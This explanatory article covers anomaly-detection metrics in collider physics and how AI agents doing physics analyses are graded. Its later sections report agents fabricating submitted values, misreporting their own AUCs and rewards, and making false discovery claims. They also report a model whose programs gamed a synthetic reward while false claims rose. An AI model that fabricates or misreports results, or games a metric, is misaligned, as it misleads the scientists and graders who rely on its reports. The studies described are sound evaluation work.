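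A random selection has equal TPR and FPR, so its SIC is √FPR and its ARGOS is zero. Because the unknown signal fraction is the same for every detector tested on the same data, the detector with the highest ARGOS at a fixed FPR also has the highest SIC. For a good detector, √FPR is much smaller than SIC, so the threshold that maximizes ARGOS is close to the one that maximizes SIC. A searcher can therefore use ARGOS to choose both the detector and the threshold.

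Multiplying ARGOS by the square root of the number of window events gives the significance of the excess. At an FPR of 0.0001, the result is 3.6 for B and 0.43 for A, the same as in the previous section but without using labels. Each value varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1, so B would usually score higher, as it should.

Without a template, the searcher could not tell whether the 136 events B selected were an excess. A template also lets the searcher compare two detectors at the same FPR. CMS had already used a simpler version of the idea. It trained each CWoLa Hunting network three times from different starting points, set the threshold to pass a fixed fraction of background, and kept the network that selected the most jets in the window.

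### Choosing models by ARGOS

Hein and colleagues tested ARGOS on simulated data from the LHC Olympics, a 2020 challenge in finding unknown particles. They added varying numbers of signal events to a million background events, about 120,000 of which fell in the mass window. Each neural network trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and the final detector averaged the network's scores from the ten best epochs. The researchers compared three ways of choosing those epochs. The standard method uses the validation loss, which is the cross-entropy on data kept out of training. The second uses the maximum ARGOS on the same validation data. The third uses the true maximum SIC, which requires labels and so served only as an upper limit.

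Choosing epochs with ARGOS worked clearly better than choosing them by validation loss, especially when there was little signal, and came close to the upper limit. The difference was largest for CWoLa Hunting, whose maximum SIC fell below 10 when the number of injected signal events dropped to 900 with validation loss, but only at about 600 with ARGOS. About 77% of injected events fall in the window, so these numbers correspond to signal fractions of roughly 0.6% and 0.4%.

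The validation loss failed for the same reason AUC does. It averages over all events, and nearly all of them are background. A classifier that gives every event a 50% chance of coming from the window has a loss of 0.693. With a signal fraction of 0.63%, even a perfect detector would lower this only to 0.691. Random errors of about three percentage points in the probabilities of background events would cancel that gain.

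In one training run with 400 signal events, the validation loss soon got worse as the network began to fit noise in the background. The network started to find the signal only after about 30 epochs, when the loss was already well past its best value. The common rule of stopping when the validation loss stops improving would have ended training before the network found anything. Maximum ARGOS followed the improvement in SIC, though with some noise, because it depends on the highest-scoring events.

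ARGOS also helped with larger choices, such as training settings and the type of classifier. The team tried 100 random combinations of training settings for each of three kinds of classifier, and choosing by ARGOS usually gave better combinations than choosing by the loss. The advantage was smaller for a type of boosted decision tree that groups input values into bins, probably because binning limits how much noise it can fit. When the team chose among the three classifiers for CATHODE, using the loss led to a much weaker one in three of ten runs.

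All these experiments used the same simulated particle, so they do not show how large the gain would be for other signals. But the derivation of ARGOS does not depend on what the signal looks like. Benne and colleagues, two of whom helped develop ARGOS, also used it to choose epochs and described the gain as slight.

### Imperfect templates and weak signals

ARGOS equals f(SIC − √FPR) only when the template matches the real background. Suppose there is no signal, and a detector selects 1% of the template but 1.1% of the background in the window. Its ARGOS would be 0.01. A detector that kept half the signal at an FPR of 1% would get about the same value if the signal fraction were 0.2%, so ARGOS would not separate a useful detector from one that responds to a flaw in the template.

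This matters most when the options being compared have different templates. Hein and colleagues also used ARGOS to choose which jet features a classifier should use. With a perfect template and plenty of signal, selecting by ARGOS always gave the most sensitive set. But with realistic templates, feature sets that the template models badly would tend to get a higher ARGOS. They therefore consider this use unready for real data until someone finds a way to correct the bias.

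ARGOS is also noisy when there are few signal events. When 400 signal events are injected, only about 150 are in the half of the window data used for validation. At very strict thresholds, a few template events can determine the value of ARGOS, just as a few background events can determine the value of SIC.

Below some signal fraction, better model selection cannot help because none of the candidate models is good. In Hallin and colleagues' tests, no weakly supervised method reached a significance of three when the signal fraction was below 0.25%, even with a perfect template. An autoencoder can still work at such fractions because it learns only what background looks like. Athanasakos and colleagues found that their autoencoder gave a modest improvement at signal fractions too low for weak supervision.

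A different weakness of these detectors is that rarity depends on the choice of variables. Amram and colleagues point out that replacing a quantity by its percentile makes every value equally common, so no event is rare. A likelihood ratio does not change, because the transformation multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

### Does choosing on the data cause false discoveries?

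A searcher who picks the model with the largest excess may be picking the one that best matched a chance fluctuation. Hein and colleagues argue in an appendix that testing the chosen model on separate data removes this risk completely, because the new data will not contain the same fluctuation. CMS did this by choosing its networks on one part of the data and searching another.

Permanently setting data aside would make a search less sensitive, so physicists usually rotate which part they set aside and combine the results. Amram and colleagues warn that this can exaggerate fluctuations. Suppose a searcher splits the data into two halves, trains a classifier on each, and applies it to the other. If both halves happen to have extra background events of the same kind, each classifier will select them in the other half, and both excesses will count toward the total. Large false excesses then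 become more common than the usual formula predicts. Amram and colleagues recommend treating the result as a local significance and repeating the whole search on simulated background to see how often such an excess appears by chance.

Separate test data do not protect against a flawed template, because the flaw affects all the data. Hein and colleagues checked whether choosing epochs by ARGOS increased background sculpting. It made no clear difference for CATHODE or with a perfect template. For CWoLa Hunting, which already sculpted the background more than the others, ARGOS increased the sculpting. They had expected this because ARGOS favors classifiers that better distinguish the window from the sidebands. In their view, such a classifier is still the better anomaly detector, and the searcher should account for the flaw when estimating the background.

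That requires knowing how large the flaw is, and is easier if the flaw is small. CMS reduced the problem in CWoLa Hunting by weighting jets in the window so that their momenta matched those in the sidebands. Without the weights, the selection strongly distorted the mass spectrum of simulated background.

ATLAS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the LHC, used real data to test for such errors. It trained a generative model on a small random fraction of the events in its search region. A rare signal would contribute too few events to this fraction for the model to learn it, so the model could produce many artificial data sets that contained only background. Running the search on them revealed a significant bias at low masses that other checks had not fully exposed. Amram and colleagues caution that this test may be too easy for methods such as CATHODE, which also use a generative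 model and may imitate artificial background more easily than real background.

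## How should an AI agent's answer to a discovery problem be graded?

An AI agent that carries out a whole search chooses the method and the threshold and decides whether to claim a discovery, but AUC measures only how well it ranks events. An agent can also fail in ways that an ordinary classifier cannot. It can tune its work to the stated metric at the expense of the real goal, feed labels into its own training by mistake, or announce a particle that isn't there.

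### Sixteen runs of the same search

Diefenbacher and colleagues ran their agents in August and September 2025, using four OpenAI models that newer ones have since surpassed. They ran each configuration 16 times. Each run used a researcher agent to plan the work, coder agents to write the programs, and reviewers to check the code and reasoning. Besides the score file, the agents had to report the mass of any new particle, the percentage of signal events, and a p-value for the background-only hypothesis.

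| Model | Successful runs, of 16 | Average maximum SIC | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1.28 | $0.87 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 1.78 | $0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 3.36 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 4.46 | $1.21 |

Even random scores can reach a maximum SIC above 1 by chance, so GPT-4o's 1.28 is hardly evidence that it found any signal. The averages also leave out failed runs, which inflates GPT-4o's average the most.

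A few runs, near 10 for GPT-4.1 and near 15 for GPT-5, pulled the higher averages up. Diefenbacher and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's results are comparable to those of humans. Its best runs support this, since CATHODE reached a maximum SIC of 14 on data with the same number of signal events. But the average GPT-5 run reached less than a third of that, even though the agents had a ready-made sample of pure background and CATHODE had to generate its own. (On the other hand, the agents had no deep-learning library.)

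In one GPT-4.1 run, the coder trained a classifier to distinguish the mixed data from the pure background, but accidentally included a label in the inputs showing which sample each event came from. The classifier therefore separated the two samples perfectly, and the run's estimate of the signal fraction was nearly 100%, when the true figure was 0.6%. The researcher agent recognized that the result was implausible but misidentified the cause, and the rerun repeated the mistake.

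The leaked label showed which sample an event came from, not whether it was signal. Every event in the mixed data had the same label, so a classifier that relied on it would give them all about the same score, and its true AUC would be close to 0.5. But its AUC between the two samples would be close to 1. With so little signal, even a perfect detector could reach only 0.503 on that measure, so a much higher value points to a leak or a bad template.

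An agent's ranking can also be much better than its conclusion. In another test, GPT-4.1 searched the full mass range, and one run produced scores with a maximum SIC of about 30. The agent saw that most scores were close to 0.5, which is normal for a weakly supervised classifier when signal is rare. It concluded that there was no new physics and tried nothing else. A grader who looked only at the score file would have counted this run among the best in the study, although the high maximum SIC may be partly noise from a few background events.

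A referee of the paper by Diefenbacher and colleagues asked how often the agents would make the opposite error of claiming a discovery in data with no signal. The reported runs don't show this, because they all used data that contained a signal. One experiment suggests that the rate would depend on the prompt. With the standard prompt, GPT-4.1 reported a mass in only two runs. When the prompt stated that the data contained new physics and asked for its mass, GPT-4.1 reported masses scattered across the whole range, though in some runs it added that the excess was not significant.

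### Rewards that match the task

Yue and colleagues graded newer models on six physics tasks in November 2026. Each model had one 30-minute session to write a program, which the graders ran on hidden data. They converted the result into a reward between 0 and 1, with 0 for a program that crashed or ran out of time.

| Task | Models | Rewards | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select Higgs decays | 4 | 0.708–0.732 | 2014 contest winner: 0.729 |
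| Correct measurements for detector effects | 5 | 0.793–0.841 | simple method: 0.700 |
| Find an unknown particle | 8 | 0.203–0.911 | simple weak supervision: 0.436 |
| Simulate particle showers | 8 | 0.000–0.739 | published models: 0.64 and 0.72 |
| Reconstruct particle tracks | 8 | 0.000–0.770 | 2018 contest winner: 0.922 |
| Find peaks in photon-pair masses | 8 | 0.487–0.782 | hand-written program: 0.689 |

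In the Higgs task, the agents submitted a selection of events, and the reward was

$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1-e^{-(\text{AMS}-2.5)}\right).$$

An AMS of 2.5 or less gets no reward, and each further improvement adds less reward than the one before. The four models' rewards correspond to AMS values of about 3.73 to 3.82, compared with 3.81 for the 2014 winner. Unlike AUC, this reward depends on the threshold, so an agent with an excellent ranking but a badly placed threshold would score poorly. None of the four models had that problem. However, the task is well documented, so the models may have seen solutions to it in training.

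For the search for an unknown particle, the reward was

$$R = S^{3/4}\,Q^{1/4},$$

where S measures sensitivity to the signal and Q measures how well the selection avoids sculpting the background. An agent with an S of 0.8 would get 0.85 if Q were 1, but only 0.48 if Q were 0.1, and nothing if Q were 0. AUC would miss this difference.

Three of the eight models scored below the simple baseline. In the best session, the model tested its method on samples with weak signals and with no signal before submitting. In some other sessions, models chose thresholds on the development data that worked poorly on the hidden data, and they overestimated their own rewards by up to 0.55. AUC would not have revealed this error either. However, the best session's method relied on the supplied background sample being accurate, which might not be true in a real search.

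### Counting peaks, including none

Yue and colleagues therefore designed a new task in which they deliberately supplied an inaccurate background simulation. Four of the hidden datasets contained no narrow peaks in the mass spectrum of photon pairs, four contained one and four contained two. The program had to report the masses of any peaks. Apart from the Higgs boson, which was present in some datasets, the peaks were weak, with expected significances of 1.4 to 5.5 standard deviations.

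A claimed mass that is δ GeV away from a true peak earns a credit of

$$c = \max\left(0,\; \frac{e^{-2\delta^2}-e^{-2}}{1-e^{-2}}\right).$$

This is 1 for an exact mass, 0.54 for an error of 0.5 GeV, and 0 for an error of 1 GeV or more. The score for a dataset that contains peaks is

$$\frac{2\sum c}{n_{\text{true}}+n_{\text{claimed}}}.$$

If there is one peak and the program reports it with an error of 0.5 GeV, the score is 0.54. Reporting a second peak that doesn't exist lowers the score to 0.36. On a background-only dataset, the score is 1 if the program reports no peaks and 0 otherwise.

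A program that never claims a peak scores 0.333 overall, and one that always claims a Higgs boson at 125 GeV scores 0.250. The lowest-scoring model's 0.487 is 23% of the way from 0.333 to a perfect score of 1, and the highest-scoring model's 0.782 is 67% of the way. Only the highest-scoring model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, beat the hand-written program.

AUC is undefined on the four datasets without signal, and on the other eight it would not show whether an agent had counted the peaks correctly. Most programs looked for the strongest peak first and then searched what was left, so they tended to miss overlapping pairs. Five of the eight programs did not report a second mass on any of the two-peak datasets. Another lowered its thresholds to find pairs and reported two masses on all four of those datasets, but it also reported a peak in pure background. Six of the eight programs reported no peaks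 on the background-only datasets.

### When the metric becomes the target

The same reward can also train a model. Yue and colleagues had an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, revise and combine its own programs over 20 generations. They kept mainly the programs that scored best on synthetic datasets, then measured the average reward on the hidden ones.

| Generation | All hidden datasets | No peak | One peak | Two peaks |
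|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.382 | 0.805 | 0.163 | 0.177 |
| 12 | 0.626 | 0.898 | 0.584 | 0.397 |
| 20 | 0.509 | 0.477 | 0.640 | 0.411 |

The reward on synthetic data reached 0.99 by generation 10. It kept rising slowly after generation 15, while the programs made more and more false claims on the hidden background-only datasets. Without those datasets, nobody would have noticed the decline, because the average over the eight datasets with peaks rose from 0.49 in generation 12 to 0.53 in generation 20.

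A smaller, 4-billion-parameter model raised its synthetic reward from 0.33 to 0.55. On the hidden datasets, its programs output no claims, so they scored exactly 0.333.

An average can also obscure where an improvement came from. After the evolution, the team trained the larger model to imitate its best programs, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning raised the average reward of its programs from 0.342 to 0.457. About 0.10 of this 0.115 gain came from the background-only datasets, so the model had mostly learned to avoid false claims. Its score on the two-peak datasets did not improve.

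*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents get different metrics for the same task. The data came from a word game with 209 players. Each second, a player could form a word, ask a neighbor for a letter, answer a request, or do nothing, which was by far the most common choice. Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, had to build models that predicted a player's next action. They were prompted to maximize a weighted AUC in 36 runs and a measure of performance on rare actions in another 36.

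The weighted AUC measures how well a model separates each action from the others, then averages the results in proportion to how common the actions are. Doing nothing therefore dominates it, and a model can score well while giving very little probability to the rare actions. The rare-event measure uses only the moments when a player did something other than nothing. If p is the probability that the model gave to the action taken, and e is how often that action occurs in the training data, the measure is the average of

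$$\frac{p-e}{e}.$$

On each metric, the runs told to optimize it scored higher than the runs told to optimize the other, and the gap was larger for the rare-event measure. The stated metric therefore affects which model an agent builds as well as its grade.

The rare-event measure is a risky target, however, because it doesn't penalize false positives. Suppose each of the three rare actions happens 2% of the time. A model that gives each one a probability of one-third regardless of the data would score (0.333 − 0.02)/0.02, or about 16, although its AUC would be 0.5. Some of the gap He and colleagues found could come from models that predicted rare actions too often. Replacing AUC with a rare-event measure helps only if the new measure also counts false positives.

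The agents estimated their own performance accurately on this task, and only one of the 72 runs was clearly overconfident. Their estimates were much less reliable when they had to simulate whole games. On one of that task's two metrics, 83% of Claude Code's runs and about half of Codex's were overconfident. The worst case was on the other metric, where an agent's own checks showed a strong result but only one of its 900 simulated games obeyed the rules.

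### High AUC for the wrong reason

An agent can get a good AUC from a method it misunderstands. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to tell muons from electrons in a simulated detector in ice, using the arrival times of the light the particles produce. One good measure is the fraction of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. When the prompt defined this measure, all five agents used it correctly and reported AUCs of 0.88 to 0.97 for particles passing 10 meters from the detector. None of the five discovered it when the prompt did not mention it.

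The unaided agents still typically reported an AUC of about 0.9 at 10 meters. Three of them measured the fraction of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's own duration. At 10 meters this was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, but at 25 meters it was 0.51 for both. The agents explained that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light, but in their own data at 10 meters, 37% of a muon's photons arrived in the first nanosecond, compared with 17% of an electron's. Their measure separated the two particles at that distance because electron events contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched the duration.

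AUC at one distance could not distinguish this fragile method from a sound one. Eulig proposes turning the agent's explanation into a prediction, then testing it under conditions that the agent did not use as evidence. This needs at most one more simulation. In the study, seven runs reached a result that looked right through wrong physics. The checks flagged four of them, including three from two Gemini models tested alongside Claude. Only someone who already knew the right measure could catch the other three. Eulig designed the checks after classifying the runs, so their results on these seven are weak evidence of how many new cases they would catch.

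Eulig grants that checking only the result is reasonable when a classifier will run on data like the test set. The explanation matters more when someone wants to apply the method under other conditions, such as a different distance or mass. Agents' claims about their results also need checking. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported almost complete separation at 10 meters, but Eulig recomputed the AUC from its data and got 0.56.

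Some agents submit numbers that no analysis produced. In *COLLIDER-BENCH* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to reproduce the expected signal counts of published LHC searches by simulation, and the graders compared their answers with hidden reference values. A language model then read the logs of 364 runs to trace the numbers, and classified 6% of the runs as ones where the agent submitted fabricated values. Most of these were by smaller and cheaper models. Some agents had typed in a fixed list of numbers, and others had submitted published values after their own simulation selected no events. A grader who compared only the final numbers might have given such answers a good score.

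### Sealed datasets

Language-model judges can be fooled, and a published answer may be in an agent's training data. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by changing the correct answer. An agent has up to 7.5 hours to develop an analysis program on one public dataset. The graders then freeze the program and run it on many sealed datasets, called worlds, each with different hidden values. In one world, the Higgs boson might have a mass of 115 GeV instead of the real 125, and the simulated detector might respond differently. Some worlds contain no signal. The number of background events varies by more than the number of signal events, so a file's size doesn't reveal whether it contains signal.

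There are four tasks: measuring the Higgs boson's mass and production rate, measuring its width, and calibrating the detector's response to leptons and to jets. An answer consists of a value x and an uncertainty σ. If the true value is t and an expert's analysis of the same world has an uncertainty of $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$, the penalty is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{(x-t)^2}{\sigma^2}-1\right).$$

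The first term grows when the uncertainty is large, and the second grows when the answer is wrong by more than its uncertainty allows, so an agent can't gain on average by overstating or understating its uncertainty. At the expert's precision, an answer that is off by one standard deviation gets no penalty, and one that is off by three gets a penalty of 4. A false discovery loses points in the same way, because the true production rate in a world with no signal is zero.

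The graders average the penalties over all worlds, add a term for any bias the worlds share, and convert the result, $\Delta$, into a score of $e^{-2\Delta}$. An agent with honest uncertainties twice as large as the expert's would score 25%, which is easy to interpret because the expert would have the same uncertainties with a quarter of the data. There are smaller penalties for flaws in the method, such as a statistical model that fits the data poorly.

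To test the grading, Novák and colleagues submitted deliberately flawed analyses. On the Higgs mass task, these were some of the results:

| Flaw | Score, relative to the expert analysis |
|---|---|
| Overstates its uncertainties threefold | 88% |
| Ignores part of the data | 76% |
| Understates its uncertainties | 34% |
| Skips the lepton calibration | 4% |
| Reports a memorized value | less than 1% |

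The grading catches memorized answers well but is less strict about some other faults. Overstating the uncertainties lowers the score only slightly, probably because the graders recalculate them from the submitted statistical model. On the lepton calibration task, a submission with some falsified measurements still got 69%.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best of the eleven models tested, averaging 60% of the expert score over the four tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 38% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 31%. Agents were often overconfident, reporting uncertainties as small as the expert's when their results were further from the truth than those uncertainties allowed.

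### How many datasets and runs?

Signal-free datasets can show whether an agent makes false claims, but it takes many of them to show that false claims are rare. A program that makes no false claims on four signal-free datasets could have a false-claim rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 signal-free datasets with no false claims. This is practical when the agent submits a program, since the graders can run it on as many simulated datasets as they like. It is much less practical if the agent has to repeat the whole analysis for each dataset.

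The penalty for a false claim determines how much evidence an agent should want before claiming a discovery. Under the scoring rule for photon-pair peaks, suppose a program knows that a dataset contains either one peak at a certain mass or nothing. Claiming the peak earns 1 point if it is real, and staying silent earns 1 point if it isn't. The best strategy is to claim whenever the peak is more likely than not, which is far looser than the five-standard-deviation rule. In general, if a correct claim gains G points over staying silent and a false one loses L, claiming pays off when the probability of a real signal exceeds

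$$\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

The penalty for a false claim would have to be 99 times the reward for a correct one to make 99% the break-even point. Equal penalties and rewards suit a task about locating weak peaks, but a high score on it doesn't show that an agent's discovery claims would meet physicists' usual standard.

Agents also vary a lot between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 8% and 89% of the expert reference in three runs of the Higgs mass task with the same prompt and settings. The average of three runs that differ this much has a standard error of more than 20 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 would take roughly 20 runs. Yue and colleagues ran each model only once per task, so small differences between the models' scores mean little.

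Reporting the best of many runs would exaggerate an agent's ability. The trained Qwen model's programs had an average reward of 0.457 on the photon-pair task, but the best of 32 scored 0.683. Yue and colleagues point out that picking this program required knowing the hidden rewards, so 0.683 is not a fair estimate of performance. The referee raised a similar concern about one of the most impressive runs by Diefenbacher and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1 found nearly the right mass and signal percentage, since some agent will report values close to the truth if there are enough runs.

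That run also had a feedback tool, which compared the agent's scores with the true labels and returned the AUC and maximum SIC. The prompt set a target maximum SIC of 20 without explaining what SIC meant. Five of the 16 runs with this prompt failed, while all 16 runs with the tool but no target succeeded. In one failed run, the agent reached a SIC of over 15 but kept going until it hit its limit on calls. Such feedback helps develop methods, but each use reveals something about the labels, so the final grade should come from data that the tool never used.

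### Are composite rewards arbitrary?

AUC has a fixed definition and no weights to choose, whereas each composite reward reflects its designers' priorities, which can determine which agent scores higher. Under the reward for finding an unknown particle, an agent with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a sculpting score of 0.4 gets 0.73, while an agent with 0.7 and 0.8 gets 0.72. If the two parts had equal weight, the first agent would get 0.60 and the second 0.75.

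The weights in HEP-Ex-Bench matter too. Novák and colleagues based them on what reviewers in a physics collaboration usually care about, and gave 0.5 to whether the reported numbers match the submitted statistical model. At that weight, understating an uncertainty threefold divides the score by three. At 0.1, the weight they gave to completeness and to computing time, it would lower the score by only about 20%. They acknowledge that the results depend on the weights and on the expert analysis used for comparison.

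Composite rewards are also hard to compare across tasks. A reward of 0.73 matched the contest winner in the Higgs task but would mean something quite different in the photon-pair task. An AUC has the same meaning in every task.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, though. AUC rises with the amount of easy background in the test set, so AUC scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable either. Hand showed that AUC also has hidden weights. The weights in a composite reward are visible, and a reader who disagrees with them can recalculate the ranking if the benchmark publishes each component separately. For the photon-pair task, Yue and colleagues report separate scores for datasets with no peak, one peak and two peaks, so a reader who cares most about false discoveries can use the no-peak score instead of the average.
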